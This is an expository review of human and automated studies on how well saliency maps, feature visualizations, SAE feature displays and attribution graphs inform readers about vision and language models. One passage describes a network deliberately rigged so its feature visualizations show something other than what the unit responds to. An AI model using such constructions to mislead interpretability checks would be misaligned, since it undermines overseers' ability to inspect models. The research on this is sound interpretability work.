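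Most saliency methods can answer all these questions if the researcher gives them a different target. For a contrastive Grad-CAM map, Elisha and colleagues take the gradient of the difference between two class scores. Because gradients add up, the result is

$$\sum_k\left(\alpha_k^{A}-\alpha_k^{B}\right)A^k=\sum_k\alpha_k^{A}A^k-\sum_k\alpha_k^{B}A^k$$

which is the map for class $A$ minus the map for class $B$, before any clipping or rescaling. Readers can't do this subtraction by eye from two ordinary heatmaps, because the software has already set negative values to zero and scaled each map separately. The contrastive version leaves out the clipping, since a negative value now means evidence for the other class.

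Their formula for comparing one class with a group is flawed because it subtracts the sum of the group's scores from the class's score. Their group of cars has ten members, so a map for "sports car" against the rest subtracts nine scores. If these are raw scores, a region that adds 1 to all ten should be neutral, but it gets 1 − 9 = −8. Subtracting the group's average would give 0.

Elisha and colleagues also propose four metrics, one for each of four kinds of question. All four work like the deletion test. For a map of "husky and not shih-tzu", the researchers black out the highest-scoring pixels in steps from 10% to 90% of the image and record how far "shih-tzu" overtakes "husky". On this metric, with the network ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 22.6 and Integrated Gradients 13.5. A method that three of the four researchers had helped develop scored highest, at 25.1.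 Scores on the four metrics aren't comparable because their formulas have different ranges, so the higher scores on the group metrics don't support the researchers' inference that groups are easier to explain than single classes.

These metrics test maps and not readers, so a map would get the same score with a clear caption or with none.

### Captions as a planted cause

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested readers and had a good idea of the right answer beforehand. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each image. For each network, they set a different chance that a random word such as "rabbit" would replace the correct caption. A network could learn to classify by the object, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on photographs without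 captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded the network relied on the object. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption.

Fifty crowdworkers then judged saliency maps of two of the networks, one trained with always-correct captions and the other with always-random ones. Each worker saw maps of only one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes with two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their maps, rated how important the object and the caption were to the model from 1 to 10, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

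The maps correctly conveyed which of the two concepts was more important only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the 12 conditions, the workers either rated the wrong concept as more important or saw no significant difference. Whenever one method led them to the right answer, the other did not. The workers were highly confident in about the same share of their right and wrong answers, so they could not tell when the maps were misleading them.

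Fifty people completed six tasks each, for a total of 300 judgements, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. The true rate could be as high as 58%, which would still be poor for a choice between two options.

It is less clear where the failure occurred. Printed letters have sharp outlines, which Integrated Gradients tends to preserve, so the workers may have correctly read maps that exaggerated the caption. They also had to weigh a small bright strip of text against a large, dimmer object, and were not told whether to compare the peaks or the totals. The known answer is also only approximate, because a network that uses both the object and the word could still do well when the word is missing. It is most certain for the network trained on random captions, because those captions did not help predict the class. Even for that network, the workers saw no clear difference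 between object and caption for cabs.

### A map for something that isn't there

CLIP and similar vision-language models accept any phrase instead of a fixed list of classes. They turn the image and the phrase into vectors and score how well the two match. A researcher can make a saliency map for that score. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Hallucinations* that when a photograph contains a dog but no cat, the map for "cat" often highlights the dog.

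Their explanation starts from the geometry of the text embeddings. Let $a$ be the embedding of "dog" and $b$ that of "cat", both of length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Then $b$ splits into a part along $a$ and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

$$b = c\,a + r, \qquad \lVert r\rVert=\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

Now assume that the saliency map $V$ is linear in the text embedding, so that the map for a sum of vectors is the sum of their maps. It follows that

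$$V(b)=c\,V(a)+V(r)$$

The map for "cat" therefore contains a copy of the map for "dog", scaled by $c$. Bilgiç and colleagues calculated the cosine for every pair of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. The average was 0.59 and no pair had a cosine of zero. For an average pair, the equation becomes

$$V(\text{cat})=0.59\,V(\text{dog})+V(r)$$

If the dog's head scores 1 in the map for "dog", the copy contributes 0.59 to its score in the map for "cat". The remainder may raise or lower that score. If the remainder were zero everywhere, the "cat" map would be a fainter version of the "dog" map, and scaling each map to its own maximum would make them identical.

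The equation doesn't guarantee a misleading map, because $r$ has a length of about 0.81 and can cancel the copy. Across five saliency methods, the correlation between the similarity of two names and the amount of false highlighting ranged from 0.18 to 0.35. Squaring these correlations suggests that similarity accounts for about 3 to 12% of the variation in false highlighting. Some of the average overlap may also come from a direction that nearly all class names share, rather than from any likeness between cats and dogs.

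The linearity assumption is only partly true because several of the methods set negative values to zero, one multiplies matrices across layers, and another uses a softmax. Bilgiç and colleagues reply that every smooth function is nearly linear for small changes, and that their correction changes the text embedding only a little. But removing one name with an average cosine similarity rotates the embedding by about 36 degrees, which does not seem small.

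A map for "cat" that highlights a dog may still be faithful, because the dog's fur and ears may raise the photograph's match with the word "cat". The map then correctly shows which part of the photograph most resembles a cat, but the reader probably takes it to show where the model detected one.

### Guessing a hidden prompt

The correction removes the overlap before computing the map. It finds the most similar embedding from a list of other names, subtracts the part it shares with the prompt's embedding, and repeats. For a photograph of a dog and a horse, the vector for "dog" might lose whatever it shares with "horse" and "sheep". The corrected maps scored about the same or slightly better on deletion and insertion tests.

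To see whether the correction helps readers, Bilgiç and colleagues recruited 200 people from 21 countries. They chose 50 photographs with at least two kinds of object and used three prompts for each, two naming objects in the photograph and one naming something absent. For each prompt they made maps with five methods, with and without the correction, which gave 1,500 heatmaps. Participants did not see the prompt and had to say which class the model was focusing on, choosing either object or "None of them". They then rated their confidence, learned the right answer and rated how well the heatmap had conveyed it.

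People identified the class more accurately with the correction, $F(1,1950)=149.8$. An $F$ value shows how firmly the data rule out chance but depends on sample size, so it helps to convert it into a share of the variation in accuracy. Setting aside the variation due to the choice of method, the correction accounts for

$$\frac{149.8}{149.8+1950}\approx 7\%$$

By the same calculation, the choice of saliency method accounts for about 15% ($F(4,1950)=87.1$). It therefore mattered more than whether the researchers had corrected the map. The correction had a smaller effect on confidence ($F=38.2$) than on accuracy.

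The experiment gave the correction an advantage it would not always have in practice. The correction's list of names contained only the two objects in the photograph and one absent object. These were nearly the same options the participants chose between, so the correction removed the overlaps most likely to confuse them. Someone with an unfamiliar photograph would have to guess which names to subtract.

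The correction was also worse at removing false highlighting than at sharpening correct maps. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs, the researchers measured how well each map overlapped with the object in the picture, once for the right name and once for an absent class. The correction should increase the overlap for the right name and reduce it for the absent class. The table shows the changes in percentage points for a list of related names that a language model wrote. SigLIP is a model of the same kind as CLIP, and DAAM makes maps from an image generator.

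| Method and model | Right name | Absent class |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionCAM, CLIP | +7.82 | +3.29 |
| Grad-CAM, SigLIP | +4.57 | +2.43 |
| CheferCAM, SigLIP | +1.94 | +1.80 |
| Grad-CAM, CLIP | +6.75 | +0.40 |
| LeGrad, CLIP | +2.67 | −0.14 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | +0.63 | −0.46 |
| AttentionCAM, SigLIP | +2.11 | −1.49 |
| CheferCAM, CLIP | +2.61 | −1.89 |
| LeGrad, SigLIP | +1.67 | −2.59 |

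In four of the nine cases, the map for an absent class covered the object better after the correction than before. On average, the overlap for absent classes barely changed, from 40.1% to 40.3%, while the overlap for the correct class rose from 48.2% to 51.6%. Bilgiç and colleagues had tuned the correction to widen the gap between these two overlaps, and they acknowledge that false highlighting sometimes increases. They suggest that other settings could reduce it more.

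The figures before the correction are more troubling. Maps for the correct name overlapped with the object by 48.2%, and maps for something absent from the photograph still overlapped with it by 40.1%. Some overlap would occur by chance, but these maps depend much more on the photograph than on the prompt.

### When the photograph gives the answer away

People who look at a heatmap over a photograph can often name the class just by recognising the object. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, separated the information in the heatmap from the information in the photograph. In the main study, they showed 176 participants faces, or pictures derived from faces, for 33 to 167 milliseconds. Participants then chose one of six expressions and up to three facial movements they had noticed, such as a raised eyebrow.

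Grad-CAM maps on their own were the worst display for both tasks, and seeing them for longer did not help people name the expression. Laying the map over the photograph helped, but at the longer durations no display led people to name the network's predicted expression more often than the plain photograph did. Participants who name the right class from an overlay may therefore be relying mostly on the photograph. These brief viewings are weak evidence about people who study a map at leisure, although Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in untimed interviews, where one person saw no "semantics about the face" in a bare saliency map.

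The same problem affects an experiment in *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026). The researchers used each explanation to mask a photograph and asked people to identify the object from what remained. People succeeded in 91.7% of trials with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with the researchers' own method. The entire study had 43 participants and 976 trials, so the two-point difference could easily be chance. High scores mean that the visible part of the photograph was recognisable, which could be true even if the mask showed the wrong part of the network's evidence.

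Some studies give people the label before they judge the heatmap. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) describes a survey in which 32 participants saw 20 groups of three images. Each group had an object's name as its title, and participants decided whether each heatmap marked a valid part of that object, such as a tyre for "car". This reasonably checks whether a heatmap fits its label, but not whether people could identify the label themselves. A heatmap on a tyre would also pass whether the feature responds to tyres, circles or dark rubber.

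### Stating the target and the comparison

Outside an experiment, nobody needs to hide the prompt, so a caption can name it and solve much of the problem that Bilgiç and colleagues tested. But naming the class can also make a bad map more misleading. If a map captioned "sheep" highlights a horse, the reader may conclude that the model mistook the horse for a sheep, even if the model gave "sheep" a very low score. The caption should therefore include the model's score for the class and whether that class was the model's answer.

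Publishing a second map for a different class makes the caption easier to check. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the two animals, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the animal they had asked for. A reader needs to see both maps to tell whether changing the class changes the map. Crowdworkers in the researchers' experiments also distinguished classes better with Guided Grad-CAM than with Guided Backpropagation.

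Contrastive maps suit readers who already have an alternative in mind. For the alternative in their tests, Elisha and colleagues chose the class with the second-highest score in the same group, which is a sensible default. A different alternative can give a different map, as the toy model shows, so the caption has to name the alternative. The correction by Bilgiç and colleagues is also a kind of contrast, because it shows what distinguishes "dog" from the names on the list, so a caption that says only "dog" would misdescribe the map.

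None of these experiments compared people who saw a map with a full caption to people who saw the same map without one. The case for stating which class or concept a map refers to therefore rests more on logic than on data, although a good caption takes almost no effort to write.

### Naming the concept

TCAV, which comes from the same paper as the caption experiment, gives a number for each concept instead of a map. If $v_C$ is the direction for a concept in the network's activations and $h_k$ is the score for class $k$, then

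$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ with } \nabla h_k\cdot v_C>0}{\text{number of images of class } k}$$

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step towards the concept raises the class score for nine images out of ten. In the experiment, the TCAV scores for object and caption closely matched the results without captions. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the workers' poor results, but the workers never saw the TCAV scores. The comparison shows that the scores were accurate, but not whether people would have understood them.

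Even a random set of images yields a direction, so a concept's name may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues guard against this by recomputing the direction many times, typically 500, with different random images for comparison, and rejecting concepts whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras. Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, have similar directions. For these, the researchers compute a direction that separates the two, so the score measures one concept relative to the other.

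An expert can learn things from a named concept that a location alone doesn't show. One network graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease was also raising the score for mild disease. The doctor advising the researchers said she would want to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for mild cases. A heatmap could have marked the aneurysms, but she would have had to compare many photographs to find the pattern.

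Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine names with locations. Their system makes such a map in several steps:

1. It collects short descriptions of each class, such as "yellow beak" for a bird, and has a separate model find those parts in photographs.
2. It keeps the descriptions that occur often and whose regions together cover the object well.
3. For each description, it averages the network's activations for matching regions, subtracts the average for other regions, and uses the resulting direction to locate the concept in a new photograph.
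4. It blacks out the located region and measures the relative fall in the class probability. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the concept gets a weight of 0.33.

As with *Visual-TCAV*, a concept's location map can stay dark when the concept is absent. The complete maps are available only for convolutional networks.

These steps do not fully justify the names. Blacking out a yellow beak removes its colour, its shape and its outline against the sky, and any of these may be the reason if the probability falls, but a reader would infer from the label that the colour played a part. The second step also favours descriptions of the object itself. If a network recognises a bird by the branch beneath it, the system may discard "branch" before it examines the network. The researchers hope their approach will reduce the influence of incidental backgrounds on explanations, but someone checking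 whether a network relies on backgrounds needs to see that influence.

Prabhakaran and colleagues use more modest names. They divide a photograph into nested shapes, describe each by its size and one of six types, such as "circle" or "elongated", and estimate its Shapley value. Readers can verify the names because they come from measurable properties like area and circularity. But the names are vague, since a large elongated shape might be a tail, a leash or a fence rail. In side-by-side comparisons, participants preferred these explanations in 60.1% of trials, against 15.2% for Grad-CAM, even though they had identified the object no more often using these explanations. The identification task used masked photographs, so it did not test the names.

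Drawings can suggest a concept without words. Zhang and colleagues generate sketches that include only the lines that matter for a prediction, such as wrinkles around the nose for disgust. At all but the shortest duration, people recalled more of the relevant facial movements from these sketches than from saliency maps or other drawings. But the software also adjusts each sketch to resemble the predicted label. A sketch for "happy" may therefore look happier than anything the network detected, and people could identify the emotion correctly without learning what the network used.

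A map labelled with a concept needs a test of that specific concept. To test the label "yellow beak", a researcher can change the beak's colour but not its shape, then its shape but not its colour. If only the colour change lowers the model's score for the bird, the label should include "yellow".

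## Whether pictures of a neuron or feature tell readers what activates it

A saliency map for "dog" is about a class that a researcher chose, but what a neuron, channel or SAE feature responds to emerges in training, so there is no correct name to put in a caption. Readers have to infer what activates it from real examples or from synthetic ones, called feature visualizations. If they have understood it, they should be able to predict its response to an input they haven't seen.

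### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a task with a correct answer. Each trial used one channel of Inception V1, an older image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one from among those that activate the channel most and one from among those that activate it least. They picked the photograph they thought activates the channel strongly, rated their confidence and then learned the answer.

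The ten people in the first experiment were right in 82% of trials (±4) when the reference images were synthetic and in 92% (±2) when they were photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Photographs also made people more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline for the synthetic images.

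Because guessing already gives 50%, these percentages look better than they are. If people know the answer in a share $k$ of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2p-1$$

On this simple model, people knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic images and in 84% with photographs.

A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between those who knew about such networks and those who did not. When people saw only one strongly activating image, which is all that many publications show, accuracy fell to 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph, so $k$ was only 30% and 46%.

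People could also do well at this task without knowing what the channel detects, by picking the photograph that looks more like the references. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, wrote a program that does this. It measured how similar each new photograph was to the closest of the nine references and chose the one with the higher similarity. Its choices matched those of people in a later version of the experiment moderately well for early layers, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and less well for later layers. Resemblance may therefore explain some of people's success, especially for channels that respond to colours and textures.

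### Covering part of a photograph

The images that activate a unit most do not always show whether it responds to a bird or to the branch under it, and people can do well in Borowski and colleagues' task without knowing which. Advocates of feature visualization expect synthetic images to help distinguish the two, because optimisation should produce only what activates the unit.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that expectation in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a square patch, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and were asked which copy activates the unit more. The researchers assigned 50 crowdworkers to each kind of reference image.

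| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% ± 3 |
| Synthetic images | 67% ± 4 |
| Photographs, or photographs mixed with synthetic images, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others, so synthetic images helped a little but did not isolate causes any better than photographs did. Two simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well. Choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose patch covers the area with less pixel variation. Many units in a classifier presumably respond to something on the main object, so a reader can often guess right from the photograph alone.

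Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. The patches may be part of the reason, because they all had the same size and shape and often could not cover exactly the part that mattered. People did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Scores also varied a lot between units. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black together but were close to chance on most.

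### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Researchers had some reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to read, because with more units there is less need for any one of them to respond to several unrelated things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task with 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

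With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Accuracy was lower with synthetic images than with photographs in every network where the researchers tested both. Adversarial training made synthetic images clearly more helpful, but accuracy was still higher with photographs.

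The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They asked about photographs from the 99th percentile, which activate the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do, instead of those with the most extreme activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic images. In a collection of a million photographs, about 10,000 activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile, and the nine reference photographs come from the very top of that group. People who study them learn what the unit's most extreme cases have in common, but may learn little about the other photographs that activate it.

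All nine networks are from 2023 or earlier and are small by current standards. Size made no visible difference to how readable their units were, but the results don't rule out more readable units in much larger networks.

### Feature visualizations that take a different path

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network whose feature visualizations show the wrong thing. They started with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. To these they added a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. A new unit $A$ combines the three:

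$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

Here $k$ is a number larger than any activation. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. For a synthetic image, $E = 0$ and $A$ equals $D$. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but optimising an image to activate it produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues rearranged the visualisations of a whole layer of Inception V1 in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

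Few people will encounter a network rigged like this, but an ordinary network might also process synthetic images differently from photographs, so the researchers tested this in Inception V1. They made a feature visualization for the unit in the last layer that represents a class such as "cat", and recorded the activations it caused in all the earlier layers. Then they measured how similar these were to the activations caused by photographs of cats, on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes.

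The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a photograph of a cat was about as similar to the "cat" visualization as to a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion is compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues found. People compare what they can see in the images, so a synthetic image full of striped fur can help them pick the right photograph even if the network processes the two images differently. The check also covered only units in the last layer, whereas Borowski and colleagues tested channels throughout the network. But people's 82% accuracy does not show that the network uses the visualized pattern when it processes a photograph. The task with covered patches comes closer to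 testing that, and in that task synthetic images helped people no more than ordinary photographs did.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no visualization of this kind can guarantee good predictions for an unknown network. A feature visualization shows where a function reaches its maximum, or sometimes its minimum too, and many different functions share both. Take two units whose activation depends on one quantity $x$ between 0 and 1:

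$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x^{10}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so their visualizations are identical. But at $x = 0.8$, $f$ is 0.8 and $g$ is about 0.11. Someone who has seen only the visualization cannot tell whether an input with $x = 0.8$ activates the unit strongly or hardly at all.

The general theorem lets the reader use any rule $D$ for turning the visualization $\Phi$ into predictions. For every unit there is another unit $f'$ with the same visualization for which

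$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

A person who always predicts the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than this, so in the worst case the visualization adds nothing. The theorem holds for neural networks in general but, like the impossibility theorem for saliency scores, it only limits what can be guaranteed. The units of a particular trained network may be much more predictable than the worst case, and people's above-chance scores suggest that some are. The near-chance scores at the 99th percentile suggest that knowing the maximum doesn't help much in predicting activations even a short way below it.

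Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods, such as looking at real examples.

### What a display of an SAE feature shows

Researchers now often study features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of single neurons, and the displays for these features rely mainly on real examples. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a typical tool, SAEfarer, which uses an SAE with 6,144 features to explore a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The page for one feature, which responds to sports statistics, shows short passages with a coloured line under each token that activates the feature, starting with the strongest activations. A histogram shows how many articles activate the feature at each strength.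 Users can also type in their own text to see whether the feature responds, and compare the feature's activation with the topic the model predicts.

Many displays also label the feature. A language model usually writes the label after reading passages that activate the feature, as Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. A model then uses the label to predict the feature's activation on other passages, and the correlation between the predicted and actual activations is the feature's interpretability score. The label is therefore a language model's guess from examples like those in the display, and it does not depend on how the feature affects the output of the model being studied.

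A label can fit every top example and still be wrong about the feature in two ways. The feature may stay silent on texts that fit the label, or it may respond to texts that do not. *Sensitivity* is the share of matching texts that activate the feature, and *precision* is the share of activating texts that match. Suppose that a collection contains 1,000 harmful requests and that three features all have the label "harmful requests":

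| Feature | Harmful requests that activate it | Other texts that activate it | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 50 | 95% | 95% |
| B | 100 | 0 | 10% | 100% |
| C | 950 | 3,800, all weakly | 95% | 20% |

For all three, the ten strongest examples could be harmful requests, so the three displays would look equally convincing. The histogram for C would show many weak activations but not what causes them. The display for B would not reveal the 900 harmful requests that the feature missed, because it contains only texts that activate the feature. Anyone who used B to detect harmful requests would miss nine out of ten.

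### How often features miss matching text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common the problem with B is. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages that activate a feature, including the ten strongest.
2. Give them to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new passages of the same kind.
3. Run the new passages through the original model and the SAE.
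4. Take the share that activate the feature as its sensitivity.

The method never uses a label, so a bad label cannot lower the score. Tian and colleagues applied it to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Most features scored well, but of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

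Ten passages give only a rough estimate for one feature. A feature that responds to 80% of matching texts would still score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time by chance, so some of the 82 features that scored in that range may respond to more matching texts than their scores suggest. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 23 that scored 0.2 or less, because a feature with an 80% response rate would score that low only about once in 13,000 tries.

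The new passages might also not have matched the originals. To check, the researchers showed people an unlabeled mix of passages that had not activated the feature, real examples, and unrelated texts. People rated 79% of the 62 failed passages as indistinguishable from the feature's examples and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the real examples as indistinguishable. Readers who see a feature's top examples would therefore wrongly expect it to respond to these passages.

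These figures probably understate the problem. Tian and colleagues excluded features that are rarely active or that stop responding when the software shortens their examples. This removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs and, they acknowledge, may favour simpler ones. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider. One known reason is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general one's cases. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because another feature covers it. The label "mathematics" would then look right to readers who see only the examples.

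Ronge and colleagues found evidence of the opposite error, in which features respond to unrelated text. They tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on SAE features with Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and they extracted features and used them to change the model's output. But some features activated unexpectedly. A coffee feature, for example, activated on "coffins", possibly because the two words share their first four letters. They also found it hard to tell features with similar themes apart. A reader looking at one feature's display would not notice this, because the examples may fit several other features just as well.

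Automatic labels can be wrong even when there is no doubt about what a unit responds to. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* tests this with 40 imaginary features, each of which activates exactly where one kind of object part appears in photographs. CLIP-Dissect, a widely used labelling method, chose the right name for 15 of the 40 from a list of 51. A new version that accounts for position got 18 right. CLIP-Dissect named the whole object instead of the part 11 times, for example calling a wing mirror a car, and the new version did so eight times. Real features are less tidy than these, so their labels are unlikely to be more reliable.

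### How people and a language model read these displays

In the same paper, the 32 people who judged heatmaps of object parts also chose labels for 15 features of an image model. For each feature, they saw the five photographs that activate it most, with heatmaps of where it is active. They could choose a label from either of the two methods, a random label or "None of the above", and they chose the new method's labels more often than the older method's. Letting people reject every label is better than forcing a choice. But the participants saw only the top examples, so they could not tell whether a feature fails to respond to other images that fit the label or responds weakly to something else. The survey therefore measures which label better fits the pictures, and that label may not describe the feature accurately.

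Kerrigan and colleagues watched five PhD students who work on interpretability use SAEfarer in two-hour sessions. The students liked the tool but found the passages too short. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether the model had misclassified an article or the article was mislabelled in the dataset. They also found it hard to reproduce some features' behaviour. A feature's activation at one token can depend on earlier text that the display cuts off, so a user who copies a passage into the test box may get a different result. The researchers did not measure whether the students understood the features correctly. Still, users can test their own text and see when it fails to activate a feature, which they can't learn from the top examples or test with a static picture in a paper.

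A much larger comparison of displays uses a language model as the reader. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra an explanation of a feature and asked it which of two photographs activates that feature more. The features came from SAEs for two recent image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and the photographs showed birds, cars or general objects. There were 5,000 pairs for each combination of image model and dataset. The researchers chose pairs that the image model represents as very similar overall but that differ greatly in how strongly they activate the feature. This makes the task harder than that of Borowski and colleagues, whose two photographs could differ in every respect.

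The table gives the average accuracy over the eight combinations of image model and dataset.

| What the language model saw | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A text label written from top examples | 63.6% | 59.0–74.1% |
| Top examples with heatmaps | 66.8% | 61.0–74.7% |
| Top examples and edited images | 67.5% | 63.8–72.3% |
| Top examples and weakly activating examples | 71.7% | 67.9–76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 72.7% | 69.2–76.2% |

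Adding photographs that barely activate the feature helped most, by about five points, probably because they rule out explanations that fit the top examples equally well. If all the strongest examples show birds with pale tails in flight, a weak example of a flying bird with a dark tail suggests that flight is not what activates the feature. Borowski and colleagues also found that people tended to do better when they saw both strong and weak examples, yet many published displays include only the strongest.

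The edited images show the effect of changing the feature. Gu and colleagues take the activation vector $h$ of an image patch, in which feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and direction $w_i$, and compute

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_i\,w_i$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles its activation. A decoder then turns the new vectors back into an image. For one bird feature, raising the activation made the tail feathers whiter, which suggested that the feature represents white tails rather than flight or posture.

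Edited images improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, but they added only about one point on top of the other two kinds of example. They may have added so little because the visible edits often did not change the feature's activation as intended. When the researchers ran the edited images through the image model again, the activation had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases.

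When shown only top examples, the language model also did better if a coloured overlay marked the active regions (70.6% correct) than if contours did (67.0%). That test used 200 features from one image model and one set of bird photographs. In another comparison with 200 features from the same source, the language model scored 63.4% with top examples, so scores for one kind of display can vary by several points. People might rank the displays differently from a language model.

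The language model was wrong in more than a quarter of cases even with the best explanation. Text labels did worst, although the same language model had written them from top examples. A one-sentence label evidently leaves out some of what the images show, so a display that replaces examples with a label gives readers less information.

### Attribution graphs

The displays so far show what activates a single feature. An attribution graph shows how features influence each other while a language model responds to one prompt. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the current form of these graphs in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains them with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG".

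The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. It imitates the parts of the model that transform each position separately, using a large set of features in place of the model's own neurons. When the largest transcoder replaces those parts without corrections, the resulting model gives the same next token as the original 18-layer model on about half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. They also hold the attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt.

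The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and the correction terms. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. The edges into a feature add up to the value that determines whether it becomes active. If a feature for "Digital" has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for saying "D", it contributes 2 to that feature. An attention heatmap has no such quantity.

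In the acronym example, the graph has three main paths. The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote their first letter, and these promote a group of features with the label "say DAG". A reader can follow this story easily, but the diagram leaves out a lot:

- **Most of the graph.** A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can still remain, so the published diagram is a further simplification.
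- **The members of each group.** A box can stand for several similar features, and an arrow shows the effect of the whole group. If one member adds 3 to a target and another subtracts 2, the arrow shows 1.
- **The reasons for attention.** The graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by directing attention, which the method does not explain.
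- **The correction terms.** These have no incoming edges, so the graph can't explain where their contribution comes from.

The labels have the same weaknesses as other feature labels. If a feature labelled "Digital" also responds to "Dental" or misses "digital" in some contexts, the diagram doesn't show it.

A graph describes an imitation of the model, which can produce the right output by a different mechanism from the model's own. Researchers therefore check the graph by intervening in the original model. They change the activations along a feature's direction and see whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the acronym example, suppressing the "Digital" features should weaken the features for saying "D" and make "DAG" less likely, while the features for "Analytics" should hardly change. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results of such experiments generally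 agree qualitatively with their graphs, with some deviations.

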